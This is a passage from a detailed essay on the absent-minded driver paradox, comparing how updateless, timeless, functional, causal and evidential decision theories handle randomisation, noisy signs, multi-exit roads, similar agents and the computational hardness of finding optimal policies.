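S receives only a string, so it cannot tell whether this is the first call or the second, but it can compute what the program does. If S answers "continue" to a share q of all possible strings, the average payoff over i and j is 4q(1 − q) + q², which is V(q). Dai's agent therefore answers "exit" to a third of the strings and "continue" to the rest.

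The credence α does not appear in this calculation. The program reaches the second call only if the first returns "continue", and the factor q already accounts for that. S does not need to determine which call is running, because it is choosing its answers for both.

Dai's agent does not need to update explicitly in other problems either. She can ignore a program that never calls her with her present input and does not otherwise depend on her answer, because her choice cannot affect it. In the driver's case there is only one program, and it always calls S, so there is no program she can ignore.

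If the driver has no coin, we can remove i and j. S must then give the same answer at both intersections, so he always continues. His reasoning never becomes circular, because he never considers leaving at only one intersection.

Some readers of Dai's post were uneasy about the coin because they thought adding noise between a decision and an act shouldn't improve the result. One commenter replied that a pseudo-random number generator is a limited kind of memory, since it has to store its position in its sequence or it would produce the same number every time. If the driver's generator restarted from the same seed at each intersection, i and j would always be equal, and he would do no better than if he had tossed one coin in the bar. Another commenter pointed out that a physical source of randomness, such as radioactive decay, needs no memory.

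Dai thought his own answer, UDT, worked, but found it unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe, because it doesn't use the probability of being at the first intersection. When commenters congratulated each other on finding the error in Piccione and Rubinstein's reasoning, he replied that this wasn't the hard part. He wanted a general algorithm that makes the right decisions and, if possible, also makes sense of the agent's beliefs.

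### One answer at a time, or all of them together

Dai's solution chooses all of S's answers at once, but his original definition of UDT did not. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formalizes both versions. In UDT 1.0, the agent has a function M(X, Y, E), which gives the probability that the world will run as history E if she returns output Y to input X. When she receives X, she calculates the expected utility of each Y and returns the best one. In UDT 1.1, the function is M(f, E), where f is a complete map from inputs to outputs. She finds the best f before considering her input, then returns the output that f assigns to it.

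Dai noticed the difference in February 2010. In *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy* (2010), he explained that he had often solved problems by looking for the best complete function, while his definition mentioned only the best output for the input received. He had assumed that choosing the best output would lead to the best function, because the agent takes account of the logical correlation between her instances.

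His counterexample was a coordination game. Two copies of an agent receive the inputs 1 and 2. Each must pick A or B, and they win only if they pick differently. Each copy may reason that the other thinks exactly as she does and will pick the same letter, so neither A nor B looks better. Suppose each copy instead chooses a complete map from inputs to answers. Two of the four possible maps win, and she can pick one of them by a fixed rule such as alphabetical order. Both copies will then pick the same map and win.

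The driver's random strings raise the same difficulty. He can get home only if he would exit on some strings and continue on others, though the strings differ only in arbitrary ways. So a UDT 1.0 driver's choice depends on what he assumes he would do on the strings he hasn't drawn.

The driver might assume that if he continues on this string, he would continue on every string. He then has only the options of a driver without a coin, so he always continues.

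Alternatively, he might take his other answers as fixed. Let ε be the probability of drawing any particular string, and let q be the share of strings on which he continues if he exits on this one. Changing this answer to "continue" raises the share to q + ε, so the value of the trip changes by

V(q + ε) − V(q) = ε(4 − 6q) − 3ε².

If there are many strings, ε² is negligible and the change is about εV′(q). The driver gains by changing the answer to "continue" when q is below 2/3 and loses when q is above 2/3. This is the same condition as for action-optimality, but here the driver hasn't used a credence about where he is.

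With three strings, the trip is worth 0 if he exits on all three, 1 if he exits on two, 4/3 if he exits on one and 1 if he exits on none. Whatever answers he starts with, he can improve by changing one at a time until he exits on exactly one string. Changing any one answer from there lowers the trip's value by 1/3. The 3ε² term, which reflects the chance that the same string comes up at both intersections, therefore breaks the tie that left Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver indifferent at 2/3.

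This test has two weaknesses. The driver can use it only if he already knows how he would answer the other strings, and it doesn't determine which strings should be the exits, since any third of them will do. With other payoffs, it can also leave him with a poor policy. On the road with three exits worth 7, 0 and 22, a driver who continues on half of the strings would do slightly worse if he changed any one answer, so he can't reach the better policy of always exiting by improving one answer at a time. *UDT1.01* (2024) compares UDT 1.0 to a player who shares a goal with everyone else in a game but considers only her own move.

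A UDT 1.1 driver compares complete maps, so he finds the best policy on either road. In general, this takes a great deal of computation. In *UDT1.01*'s model, the number of policies grows double-exponentially with the length of the agent's history. Even the driver has 2¹⁰⁰ possible maps if there are a hundred strings. But the payoff depends only on how many strings he continues on, so he needs to compare only the 101 possible counts, of which 67 is the best.

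Under many maps, the driver continues on exactly 67 strings, and all of these maps serve him equally well. Because he draws a fresh string at each intersection, he could even use one such map at the first exit and another at the second without losing anything. In Dai's coordination game, by contrast, two copies who chose different winning maps would give the same answer and lose.

### One output at both intersections

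Timeless decision theory seems well suited to the driver's situation because the agent chooses one output for every place where her computation runs (Yudkowsky, *Timeless Decision Theory*, 2010). The driver's computation runs at the first intersection and may run again at the second, although no one is simulating him. If its output is a probability of continuing, he sets that probability at both intersections.

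This rules out the argument that leads to 4/9, in which the driver applies a new rule from now on but assumes that he followed the old one before. Yudkowsky objects to such suppositions. In his example, a man deciding whether to chew gum imagines choosing differently while everyone else who uses his decision procedure chooses as before, so one computation would have two outputs. For the same reason, a timeless driver would not test a rule as Aumann, Hart and Perry do. When he considers a new p, he must suppose that he uses it at both exits, so α must change too.

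It is less clear whether he should update on being at an intersection. If he does not, he maximises V(p) and continues with probability 2/3. If he does, he continues with the same probability as an evidential driver: 2/3 if he is a halfer and 0.53 if he is a thirder.

Yudkowsky does not decide between these readings in his paper. He describes the core of the procedure but postpones the formal algorithm because he wants to add steps related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's proposal of ratifiability. (A decision is ratifiable if it still looks best assuming one has made it.) In a footnote, he lists Aumann, Hart and Perry's paper among several new decision theories, but he does not discuss the driver there. Dai had already asked in 2009 whether TDT gives the right answer to the driver's problem. He wrote that he couldn't tell because the theory was "not specified formally enough" for him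 to apply it mechanically.

The reading with thirding has an odd consequence. *The absent-minded variations*, a short story about someone who keeps waking up inside versions of the driver's problem, includes one version with an extra stop. Suppose the disastrous area contains a third intersection that looks just like the other two, and that both roads from it are worth 0. The driver's choice there makes no difference to anything. But he now makes exactly two decisions on every trip, whichever way he goes. If he uses p everywhere, he visits the first intersection once per trip, the second p times on average and the new one 1 − p times. His expected payoff at an intersection is

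[V(p) + p(4 − 3p) + (1 − p) × 0]/2 = V(p).

He therefore goes back to continuing with probability 2/3. Only the denominator has changed, from 1 + p to 2. It is hard to see why a stop where nothing is at stake should affect how he drives at the other two exits, and this is a good reason not to combine TDT with thirding.

 Combining a causal choice with thirding avoids the problem, because the extra intersection adds nothing to the difference between continuing and leaving.

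### The output of a function

According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Timeless Decision Theory*, functional decision theory has replaced TDT. Yudkowsky and Soares define functional decision theory by the question an agent should ask: "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" They compare an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that work out the same sum, so must show the same answer. The driver is more like one calculator that someone uses twice.

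Yudkowsky and Soares also give a formula. Let x be what the agent has observed, P her probabilities and G a graph of what depends on what. She picks the option a with the highest

expected payoff given do(FDT(P, G, x) = a),

where "do" means setting the output of her decision function to a and tracing the effects through the graph. Their formulas for CDT and EDT also condition on the observation x, but this one does not. An FDT agent responds to an observation by changing which output she considers setting. At an intersection, the driver considers the output for "I am at an intersection" and judges it by the probabilities he had in the bar. If his options are different probabilities of continuing, each is worth V(p), and he chooses 2/3. (The definition allows only finitely many options, so with a coin he can adjust in steps of one per cent, he would choose 67%.)

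In an informal passage, Yudkowsky and Soares allow the agent's model of the world to be a probability distribution already updated on her observations. A driver who updated by thirding before he applied the formula would choose 0.53 instead. But this reading conflicts with their recommendation to take only one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the $1,000,000. If she conditioned on what she sees, she would have no reason to leave behind the $1,000 in the other box.

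The formula selects an output, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects a policy. They note that the difference doesn't matter for the problems in their paper. It doesn't matter for the driver either if his only observation is that he is at an intersection, because a policy with one possible input specifies just one output.

It does matter if he draws a random string first and treats it as part of his observation. Under the formula, he then considers changing his answer to that string, and the graph determines whether his answers to other strings change too. This puts him in the same position as under UDT 1.0. If the graph links all his answers, he always continues and receives a payoff of 1. If it treats them as independent, the formula gives only the condition for action-optimality. This question doesn't arise in the policy version, under which he continues on two thirds of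 the strings.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they do not know how to construct such graphs in general, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. In a referee report on their paper, Schwarz objected that they ask an agent to suppose that a mathematical function returns something it does not return, but don't explain how to calculate probabilities under that supposition. He suggested that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses the option in question, which is an ordinary claim about the world. For a driver who outputs a single p, the choice between these suppositions hardly matters, because on either one he uses p at both exits and the trip is worth V(p).

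Yudkowsky discusses the driver in the Arbital article *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, where he uses "logical decision theory" for the whole family of theories that includes TDT, UDT and FDT. He writes that a logical decision theorist gets 2/3 by the same calculation the driver makes in the bar, and finds it strange that the reasonable answer should require any other calculation. He is less impressed by Aumann, Hart and Perry's way of reaching 2/3, because their indifferent driver seems to need a further principle for choosing the rule that makes every option look equally good.

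Yudkowsky's example of a logical decision theory is "the updateless form of timeless decision theory". The word "updateless" is important because a timeless driver who updates by thirding would not get 2/3. The article also mistakenly gives 3/5 as the probability that a driver who follows the plan is at the second intersection. That is the probability that he is at the first, since the article puts the odds at three to two in favour of the first. The formulas that follow are correct.

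### A sign that is sometimes wrong

A commenter on Dai's post asked what the driver should do if he has some idea of where he is. Suppose each intersection has a sign that reads "first" or "second", and each sign is independently right with probability r. The driver's policy now consists of the probability a of continuing when the sign reads "first" and the probability b of continuing when it reads "second".

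He continues at the first intersection with probability ra + (1 − r)b, and at the second with probability (1 − r)a + rb. The value of the trip is therefore

[ra + (1 − r)b] × [4 − 3((1 − r)a + rb)].

At r = 0.6, he should always continue when the sign reads "first". With a = 1, the value becomes

(0.6 + 0.4b)(2.8 − 1.8b) = 1.68 + 0.04b − 0.72b²,

which is highest at b = 1/36. So when the sign reads "second", he exits 35 times out of 36. The trip is worth about 1.68, compared with 1.33 if there were no signs.

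| Chance the sign is right, r | Continue on "first", a | Continue on "second", b | Value of the best policy | Value of always obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.31 | 1.36 | 1.29 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.19 | 1.48 | 1.46 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

At r = 0.5 the signs carry no information, and any a and b that average 2/3 do equally well. When r exceeds (1 + √7)/6, or about 0.61, the driver should always obey the sign.

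The commenter first compared only two policies, obeying the sign and ignoring it. Obeying is better only if r is above about 0.52, so he concluded that a driver with a less reliable sign should ignore it. Dai pointed out that the driver can also randomise differently depending on what the sign reads, and can then always gain something from better information.

An updateless driver follows the best policy, even when it seems to conflict with his credences. Suppose r is 0.6 and he always obeys the sign. He sees "second" at the first exit on 40% of trips. He reaches the second exit on 60% of trips and sees "second" there on 60% of those, or 36% of all trips. So when the sign reads "second", a thirder should think he is slightly more likely to be at the first exit. He should still leave almost every time he sees "second", because that is part of the best policy, whereas if he acted on whichever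 exit seemed more likely, he would never leave the road.

Dai had in mind a different arrangement, in which chance fixes both signs before the trip. Suppose both signs are right with probability 0.2, both read "first" with probability 0.4 and both read "second" with probability 0.4. Each sign is still right 60% of the time, but a driver who obeys them now expects only 0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.2, which is less than he would get by ignoring them. His best policy is to continue with probability 8/9 on "first" and 4/9 on "second", for an expected payoff of 1.42. He gets home only if he acts differently at the two exits, and these signs read the same on four trips out of five. To find his best policy, he therefore has to know how the signs' errors are correlated as well as how reliable each sign is. An updateless agent would learn this from the program that describes the trip.

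*The absent-minded variations* considers a light that marks the first exit but fails to come on there with probability N. It never comes on at the second exit. The driver continues whenever he sees the light, and otherwise continues with probability p. He gets past the first exit with probability 1 − N + Np, so his expected payoff is (1 − N + Np)(4 − 3p). If N is at least 3/7, the best choice is p = (7N − 3)/(6N).

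This is Piccione and Rubinstein's formula for the driver who abandons his plan, with N in place of α. At N = 3/5, the best p is 1/3 and the trip is worth 1.8, as in their driver's calculation. That calculation would be correct if a light guided him past the first exit on two trips out of five, but the original road has no such light.

Without any sign, and with a coin, the theories give the driver the following advice.

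| Theory | What he chooses | What he updates on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT 1.0, other answers fixed | The answer to the string he drew | Nothing | No single change helps when he continues on about 2/3 of strings |
| UDT 1.0, all answers linked | The answer to the string he drew | Nothing | Always continue, worth 1 |
| UDT 1.1 | A complete map from strings to answers | Nothing | Continue on 2/3 of strings |
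| TDT without updating | The output at both intersections | Nothing | 2/3 |
| TDT with halving | The output at both intersections | Being at an intersection | 2/3 |
| TDT with thirding | The output at both intersections | Being at an intersection | 0.53 |
| FDT, published formula | The function's output for "I am at an intersection" | Nothing | 2/3 |
| FDT, published formula, with the string as part of the observation | The function's output for the string he drew | Nothing | As for UDT 1.0 |
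| FDT, policy version | A complete map from observations to outputs | Nothing | 2/3 |

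## When do act-based and policy-based choice give different answers?

On the original road, a causal thirder and a policy-based driver both continue with probability 2/3. They agree because the driver can continue with any probability he chooses, because V(p) has a single peak, and because the person at the other intersection is the driver himself. If any of these conditions changes, the two approaches can give different answers.

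### Taking away the coin

A policy-based driver who cannot randomise always continues, since that is the better of his two plans.

If the driver cannot randomize, his only plans are to always continue or always leave. Neither is action-optimal in Aumann and colleagues' sense, because expecting either act at the other intersection makes the opposite act look better. If he expects to continue there, leaving is worth 2 and continuing 1, and if he expects to leave there, leaving is worth 0 and continuing 4. The proof that the best plan is always action-optimal does not apply to him because it relies on small shifts in probability, which he cannot make.

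An evidential driver avoids this trouble, even though he too chooses act by act. He supposes that he does the same thing at both exits, so continuing takes him to the motel and leaving takes him to the disastrous area. He therefore continues, whether he is a halfer or a thirder. So the disagreement is between policy-based choice and causal act-based choice.

Whether act-based and policy-based choice disagree also depends on the payoffs. Suppose home is still worth 4 but the motel is worth m, somewhere between 0 and 4. Always continuing is still better than always leaving. A causal driver who expects to always continue values leaving at 2 and continuing at m, so he follows the rule if m is at least 2. If he could use a coin to continue with probability p at each exit, the trip would be worth 4p(1 − p) + mp². The slope of that curve at p = 1 is 2m − 4, which is negative when m is below 2. Randomising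 would therefore improve on always continuing in exactly the cases where the causal driver departs from that rule.

A causal driver may lack a stable rule even if he can toss a coin. With one toss of a fair coin at each exit, he can continue with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, and before the trip these rules have expected payoffs of 0, 1.25 and 1. A policy-based driver therefore uses the coin. A causal driver who expects to use it values continuing at 2 and leaving at 4/3, so he continues without tossing it, and again no rule is stable. Two tosses let him continue with probability 3/4, which is now the best rule, but if he expects to follow it, he would rather leave. No fixed number of fair tosses gives a probability of exactly 2/3, but with enough of them he has almost nothing to gain by departing from the best rule.

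Cooper and colleagues accept that the version of CDT they study works badly when the agent cannot randomise. A causal theorist can say that when no option passes the theory's test, the theory makes no recommendation rather than a wrong one. But the driver still has to either turn or drive on, and the policy-based theory does recommend one of these.

### A road with three exits

Aumann, Hart and Perry's road with three exits, worth 7, 0 and 22, with 2 for driving past them all, can separate the two approaches even when the driver has a coin. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he can expect

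V(p) = 7(1 − p) + 0 × p(1 − p) + 22p²(1 − p) + 2p³ = 7 − 7p + 22p² − 20p³.

The slope of the expected payoff with respect to p, the probability of continuing, is −7 + 44p − 60p². It is zero at p = 7/30 and p = 1/2, positive between those points and negative outside them. If a causal thirder at an intersection expects to continue with probability q, his gain from continuing instead of leaving is the slope at p = q divided by the expected number of visits, 1 + q + q². So he prefers to leave if q is below 7/30 or above 1/2, prefers to continue if q is between them, and is indifferent if q equals either value. The action-optimal rules are therefore to continue with probability 0, 7/30 or 1/2.

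| Rule, q | Value before the trip | Expected visits | Thirder's expected payoff at an intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 7/30 | 6.31 | 1.29 | 6.37 |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | 1.75 | 7.14 |

Only the rule of always leaving is planning-optimal. The rule 7/30 is particularly poor because a small change in either direction would increase V. It passes the test because a driver who expects to follow it is indifferent between leaving and continuing.

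The last column ranks the rules differently. A driver who continues half the time visits the three intersections in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, so his credences by thirding are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. From the first intersection his rule is worth 6.5. From the second it is worth 6, and from the third 12. His expected payoff is

(4 × 6.5 + 2 × 6 + 1 × 12)/7 = 50/7,

which exceeds 7 because trips that reach the third exit count three times.

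An evidential thirder, who ranks rules by this figure and lets his credences vary with the rule, chooses p ≈ 0.495, where the figure peaks (slightly below the 1/2 given by the commenter JBlack). He earns about 6.5 per trip when he could have earned 7. An evidential halfer values each rule at V(p) and leaves.

A causal thirder, by contrast, does not prefer the worse rule to the better one. He can choose whether to leave or continue here, but not what he does elsewhere, so he is not choosing between a rule worth 7 and one worth 50/7. If he expects to leave everywhere, he is sure he is at the first exit, where leaving is worth 7 and continuing is worth 0, because he would leave at the second exit. If he expects to continue half the time, leaving and continuing are both worth 50/7. His theory therefore permits both rules, as well as continuing with probability 7/30, and does not choose among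 the three.

### Who chooses among the stable rules?

In a game between different people, no player can choose the equilibrium alone, and something outside the game, such as custom, often determines it. Aumann, Hart and Perry answer that the driver, being one person, can choose it himself, but only "before he starts out" (quoted by Piccione and Rubinstein). In the bar he should choose to leave at every intersection. If he chose 1/2 by mistake, he should keep to 1/2 when he reaches an intersection. If he made no choice, he will have "some hard thinking to do".

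An act-based theorist can use this answer if the driver actually made a plan. Adopting a rule in the bar is an act that causes what he does at every intersection, so a causal reasoner in the bar prefers 7 to 6.5. On the road, his memory of the plan is ordinary evidence about how he behaves at other intersections. Given that evidence, leaving is the best act, and he never has to evaluate a policy at the intersection.

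But as dadadarren points out, the driver may first think about the problem at an exit, with no plan to remember. Dadadarren suggests that even separate people might settle on the stable rule with the highest payoff. If the driver does this using the payoffs he calculates on the road, he chooses 1/2. To choose 0, he must use the payoffs as calculated in the bar, and an act-based theory gives him no reason to do that on the road.

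JBlack replied that a driver who reasons his way to 1/2 at any intersection will also do so at the first one, where 1/2 is a mistake. This is a good reason to prefer 0. However, JBlack is judging the reasoning by what would happen if the driver followed it at every intersection, which is effectively policy-based choice.

The two approaches can also disagree about a single act. Suppose the driver normally continues with probability 0.4 at every exit out of habit, but this once he stops to think. By thirding, leaving is worth 6.74 and continuing 7.38, so a causal driver continues. If a policy-based driver reasons that the best rule for this road is always to leave, he leaves and gives up 0.64.

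The causal driver does better here because his decision has no influence on the exits where habit takes over. The policy-based driver can do equally well if he treats the habit as a fact about the road and chooses a policy only for the rare occasions when he thinks, since he then continues too. But he has to know which of his decisions the policy covers, and the instruction to choose the best policy doesn't specify that.

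### Agents who are only similar

Planning in the bar helps a causal reasoner because all the decisions he wants to coordinate result from the plan. Planning doesn't help when the other decision is made by someone who merely thinks as he does. It may also not help in Newcomb's problem. Cooper and colleagues note that if the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal planner still prefers to take both boxes, however early in life he makes the plan. Their approach, which modifies the agent's self-locating beliefs, does not require a planning stage.

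A *dependence function*, F, describes the link between the two parties. If the agent takes an action with probability p, the other party takes it with probability F(p). For an exact copy, as in the original driver problem, F(p) = p.

Now suppose the driver is drowsy by the second exit on the original road, and one time in five he chooses there by tossing a fair coin. Then F(p) = 0.8p + 0.1, and the trip is worth

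p(4 − 3F(p)) = 3.7p − 2.4p².

The best rule is p = 37/48, or about 0.77, with an expected payoff of 1.43. A causal thirder who counted every visit to the second exit as one where his choice took full effect would give that exit too much weight and choose a p of about 0.69. He can correct this by counting only 80% of those visits. Under the best rule, this raises his credence that he is at the first exit from 0.56 to 0.62, and he then has no reason to depart from the rule.

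Cooper and colleagues extend this correction to other kinds of dependence, which they call *generalised generalised thirding*. For each party, the agent multiplies the expected number of visits by a weight that reflects how strongly that party's behaviour responds to a small change in hers. She also adjusts what she expects her act to do if she is in that party's place. They prove that if F is differentiable (has a definite slope everywhere), CDT with these beliefs accepts exactly those policies whose value, judged beforehand, does not slope upward in any available direction. These policies always include the best one.

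As on the road with three exits, other policies may be among them too. Dorothea, in their prisoner's dilemma, gets 3 if she and her twin Theodora both cooperate and 2 if both defect. She gets 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she does so on both of her awakenings. In one version,

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

at each awakening, so Dorothea can expect 3F(p)² + 2(1 − p). Three of her policies are stable.

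| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Value beforehand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 1.68 |
| 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is her best policy, and the middle one is her worst. The modified beliefs permit her to follow the best policy but don't lead her to it.

Cooper and colleagues also study a second way to arrive at such beliefs, in which Theodora simulates Dorothea. If Theodora runs N simulations and responds to what they do, her probability of cooperating is a polynomial in p of degree at most N. Simulations can reproduce F exactly only if F is a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients. The version above meets this condition, with three simulations per awakening.

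In a second version, Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time, and Theodora cooperates at each awakening with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). No finite number of simulations reproduces this square-root function exactly, but a large number comes close. With 100 simulations per awakening, Dorothea must assign probability 200/201 to being one of Theodora's simulations. Each simulation has very little influence on Theodora, which almost cancels the effect of their large number. Cooperating is still slightly better, which agrees with her best policy of always cooperating. Cooper and colleagues show that for any continuous F, some sequence of stable policies in these approximate models converges to the best policy in the original problem.

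The beliefs are less convincing. In this second version, one acceptable set of weights gives Dorothea a credence of 1/6 that she is herself, and another gives her 1/3. Always cooperating is stable under both, because differences in what she expects her act to do offset the difference in credence. The drowsy driver has the same freedom, since he could count all his visits to the second exit and treat his choice there as 80% effective. Cooper and colleagues want beliefs that justify good policies, not just a device for reaching them. If an agent can halve her credence that she is herself without changing any of her choices, it is hard to see what evidence that credence reflects.

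### Where no belief will do

Cooper and colleagues show that the approach fails if F has a jump. A variation on the driver's trip helps explain why. Suppose the driver continues with probability p, and a companion who knows p takes the wheel at the second exit. The companion goes home if p is 1/2 or less and drives on to the motel otherwise. The trip is worth 4p up to p = 1/2 and p beyond it, so the driver's best rule is to continue with probability 1/2, which is worth 2.

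CDT accepts a rule that mixes two acts only if the acts are equally good. If the driver is at the first exit, continuing is 4 better than leaving, since he expects his companion to go home. For the two acts to be equally good overall, he needs some credence that he is in effect the companion, for whom continuing is 3 worse than leaving. Let w be the odds that he is the companion rather than himself, multiplied by the influence his choice has in that case. He is indifferent if 4 = 3w, or w = 4/3.

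If home is instead worth 3, the best rule is still 1/2, but indifference requires 3 = 2w, or w = 3/2. The driver would have to change his belief about who he is because home had become less attractive. Cooper and colleagues rule out beliefs that depend on the payoffs, and no fixed w works in both cases. When F is smooth, its slope gives a single weight that works for all payoffs, but here the best policy is at a jump, where F has no slope.

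They also assume that once the policies are fixed, the parties randomise independently each time they act. They show that this assumption is necessary too. For example, the driver's choices are not independent if his random number generator restarts from the same seed at each exit. He then makes the same choice at both exits, as with a single coin toss in the bar, and never gets home. The trip is therefore worth p, and his best rule is always to continue.

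A causal thirder who expects to continue everywhere would rather exit, just as he would without a coin. If he chooses before looking at the generator's number, the only rule he accepts is to continue with probability 2/3, which now earns him an average of just 0.67 per trip. He judges each act as if he could change it alone and so act differently at the two exits, but every rule he can follow with this generator makes him act the same way at both. The effects of changing one choice at a time therefore don't add up to the effect of changing the rule, though they would if the draws were independent.

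### How hard it is to find the best policy

Finding the best rule for two or three exits takes a few lines of algebra, because the driver has a single probability to set. More generally, an agent who remembers everything can find her best plan in polynomial time, which grows moderately with the size of the problem. Tewolde and colleagues show that with imperfect recall the task is NP-hard, even if the agent has only one information set and no trip involves more than three moves. An example is a driver who faces three identical junctions, each with a great many turnings, and must set a probability for every turning. The task is hard because maximising polynomials is hard, and any polynomial can be turned into a problem of this general type. Ordinary forgetting without absent-mindedness also makes the task NP-hard once there are enough information sets.

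Finding a nearly optimal policy is also hard. Unless the complexity classes NP and ZPP are equal, which most researchers believe they are not, no algorithm can get within every chosen margin of the best value in time that grows polynomially as the problem grows and the margin shrinks.

Stable policies are easier to find. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) compares the tasks at two levels of precision. The permitted error may be exponentially small relative to the size of the problem at the finer level, but only polynomially small at the coarser level.

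| What the agent looks for | Finer precision | Coarser precision |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that reaches a target value | NP-complete | No polynomial method unless NP = ZPP |
| A policy stable under EDT with halving | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| A policy stable under CDT with thirding | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

PLS and CLS are classes of local search problems, in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. CLS is contained in PLS, so a policy that meets the causal standard is probably easier to find than one that meets the evidential standard. The positive results for EDT also assume that the number of actions at each information set stays fixed. With only one information set, a policy stable under EDT with halving is the best policy, so if many actions are allowed, finding a stable policy is as hard as finding the best one.

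An agent with limited time will probably have to search locally, adjusting her policy until no small change helps. She may then stop at a policy that a causal thirder would accept, even if she was looking for the best one. On the road with three exits, a search that starts at p = 0.2 moves down to p = 0, which is worth 7, while one that starts at p = 0.3 moves up to p = 1/2 and stops there, with a policy worth 6.5.

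So a policy-based theory such as UDT 1.1 gives her a standard she often cannot meet. The standard still affects what she does, because she can search from several starting points, compare the resulting policies by their expected value before the drive, and keep the best. A causal thirder who has found one stable policy has no reason to look for another. Repeated searches would quickly solve the three-exit problem, but given the hardness results, we should not expect a manageable number of searches to be enough in general.

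Some agents are deliberately designed to forget. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games*, the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em poker relied on models that discard unimportant details of earlier play. This frees computing power for a more detailed model of the present hand.

In a game with an opponent, there may be no stable pair of best policies. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes a penalty taker who picks a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, when she has forgotten her first choice. Her shot works only if the two choices match, and the goalkeeper has to guess which side she will pick. If both players choose sides at even odds, she could raise her expected payoff from 0 to 1 by settling on one side for both choices. But then the goalkeeper would dive that way, and she would want to switch. The game therefore has no equilibrium in which each player follows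 the best policy against the other, and deciding whether a given game has one is probably harder than any problem in NP.

If she chooses causally, she considers changing one choice at a time. As long as her other choice and the goalkeeper's are each equally likely to be left or right, both directions are equally good for her, so even odds are stable. This game therefore has an equilibrium under act-based choice but not under policy-based choice, but only because she overlooks the improvement she could make by changing both choices together. She could make her two choices match and still be unpredictable if she tossed one coin in advance and went left twice on heads and right twice on tails, but she wouldn't remember the result.

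## Does choosing a policy dissolve the paradox?

The driver's plan conflicted with the principle that he should do whatever has the highest expected payoff given his present beliefs. A driver who chooses policies doesn't use that principle. At an intersection he asks the same question as in the bar and gets the same answer, 2/3. The conflict doesn't arise because he doesn't check that answer against a separate standard for single acts.

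Dai and Yudkowsky both conclude from this that the paradox dissolves. Yudkowsky adds that simplicity counts in favour of a theory of choice, though other things count as well. Dai guesses at why Aumann, Hart and Perry didn't propose the same solution. They may have thought it too obvious to publish, or felt that the probability of being at the first exit should play some part. They may also have been thinking of humans rather than an AI that can modify itself to use any decision theory.

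A critic can reply that ignoring a calculation doesn't show where it goes wrong. How much the policy-based answer resolves the paradox depends on how well it withstands more specific objections.

### What should he believe?

Dai himself found the answer unsatisfying as an account of belief, because the driver never uses the probability that he is at the first exit. One commenter on his post replied that this probability depends on how the driver decides, so he can't use it to decide, but he can calculate it once he has settled on continuing with probability 2/3.

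Another commenter showed how the driver could reason about where he is without counting any trip twice, by crediting each trip's payoff to only one of the exits. If he credits it to the first, he gets V(p). If he credits it to the second, he gets there with probability p and then expects 4 − 3p, which makes p(4 − 3p), or V(p) again. (The second method works only because leaving at the first exit pays nothing.)

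These replies leave open which credence he should have. Suppose that at each intersection someone sells him a ticket that pays $1 if the trip ends safely, at home or at the motel. Under the plan he buys 5/3 tickets per trip on average and collects $1.33, so a fair price is 80 cents. If the seller instead charges him and pays him only once per trip, a fair price is 67 cents. The first price matches the thirder's credence in a safe ending and the second matches the halfer's. A policy-based driver will pay either price, depending on the terms, and need not treat either number as his credence. This lets him make every decision he faces, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to know how likely a safe ending is.

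Milano and Perea think the driver's beliefs change for a good reason when he sees an exit, so he cannot rationally commit himself to 2/3 if he will be free to choose on the road. He would regret the commitment at the exit, where 0.53 looks better to him. Committing to 0.53 would be no more rational, because in the bar he thinks it is the worse rule. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the sirens to make him irrational, but the driver has no such reason to bind himself, since he expects to be perfectly rational.

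Milano and Perea also consider whether the driver, while still in the bar, should defer to the beliefs he will have later. Bas van Fraassen's principle of reflection requires a person's present credence to match the credence she expects to have in the future. But Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed that the principle can fail if she won't know when that future time has come. The driver is in this position, because he won't know that he is at the first exit when he gets there. Milano and Perea conclude that 2/3 is right only for a driver who cannot change course on the way.

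The regret that Milano and Perea describe is odd, because the driver knows that the plan earns more per trip. He can regret it only if he cares about an average over visits, even though he collects one payoff per trip. Milano and Perea also say that the commitment would expose him to a sure loss from a bookmaker, but their bets don't guarantee a loss for a driver who keeps to 2/3 and bets at a thirder's odds.

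### A driver who never planned

So far we have assumed that the driver can plan in the bar before he starts out. Gilboa's version has no planning stage, and a driver might well start thinking about the exits only when he sees one. This matters to Aumann, Hart and Perry, who hold that he can coordinate his choices only before he starts out.

In 2010 a LessWrong commenter called Perplexed defended Aumann, Hart and Perry's paper against Dai's post. Perplexed said they had never abandoned the best plan, and had offered action-optimality only for someone who insists on reasoning at the intersection. Dai could find no such statement in the paper. He read it as saying that the driver works out the plan at the start and remembers it, then at each intersection calculates all the action-optimal rules and picks the one that matches the plan. Dai thought this was roundabout. He also asked why a driver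 who arrives without a plan should find the decision hard, if he could calculate the best plan on the spot.

A driver who has never been in a bar can maximise V(p) at the wheel, because the formula describes the road. He must judge the rules from some point in time, and a critic may ask why that should be the start of the trip. On this road, an earlier point would give the same best rule. Suppose he judges from the morning, when there was only an even chance that he would go out. Each rule is then worth ½V(p) plus a constant for the evenings he stays in, so the best p is still 2/3.

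The calculation doesn't by itself give the driver a reason to act on the result. A rule he adopts in the bar causes what he does at both exits. If he first thinks about what to do at the second exit, his choice can't affect what happened at the first, so he may ask why he should judge that choice by the value of the whole trip.

### Control over the other exit

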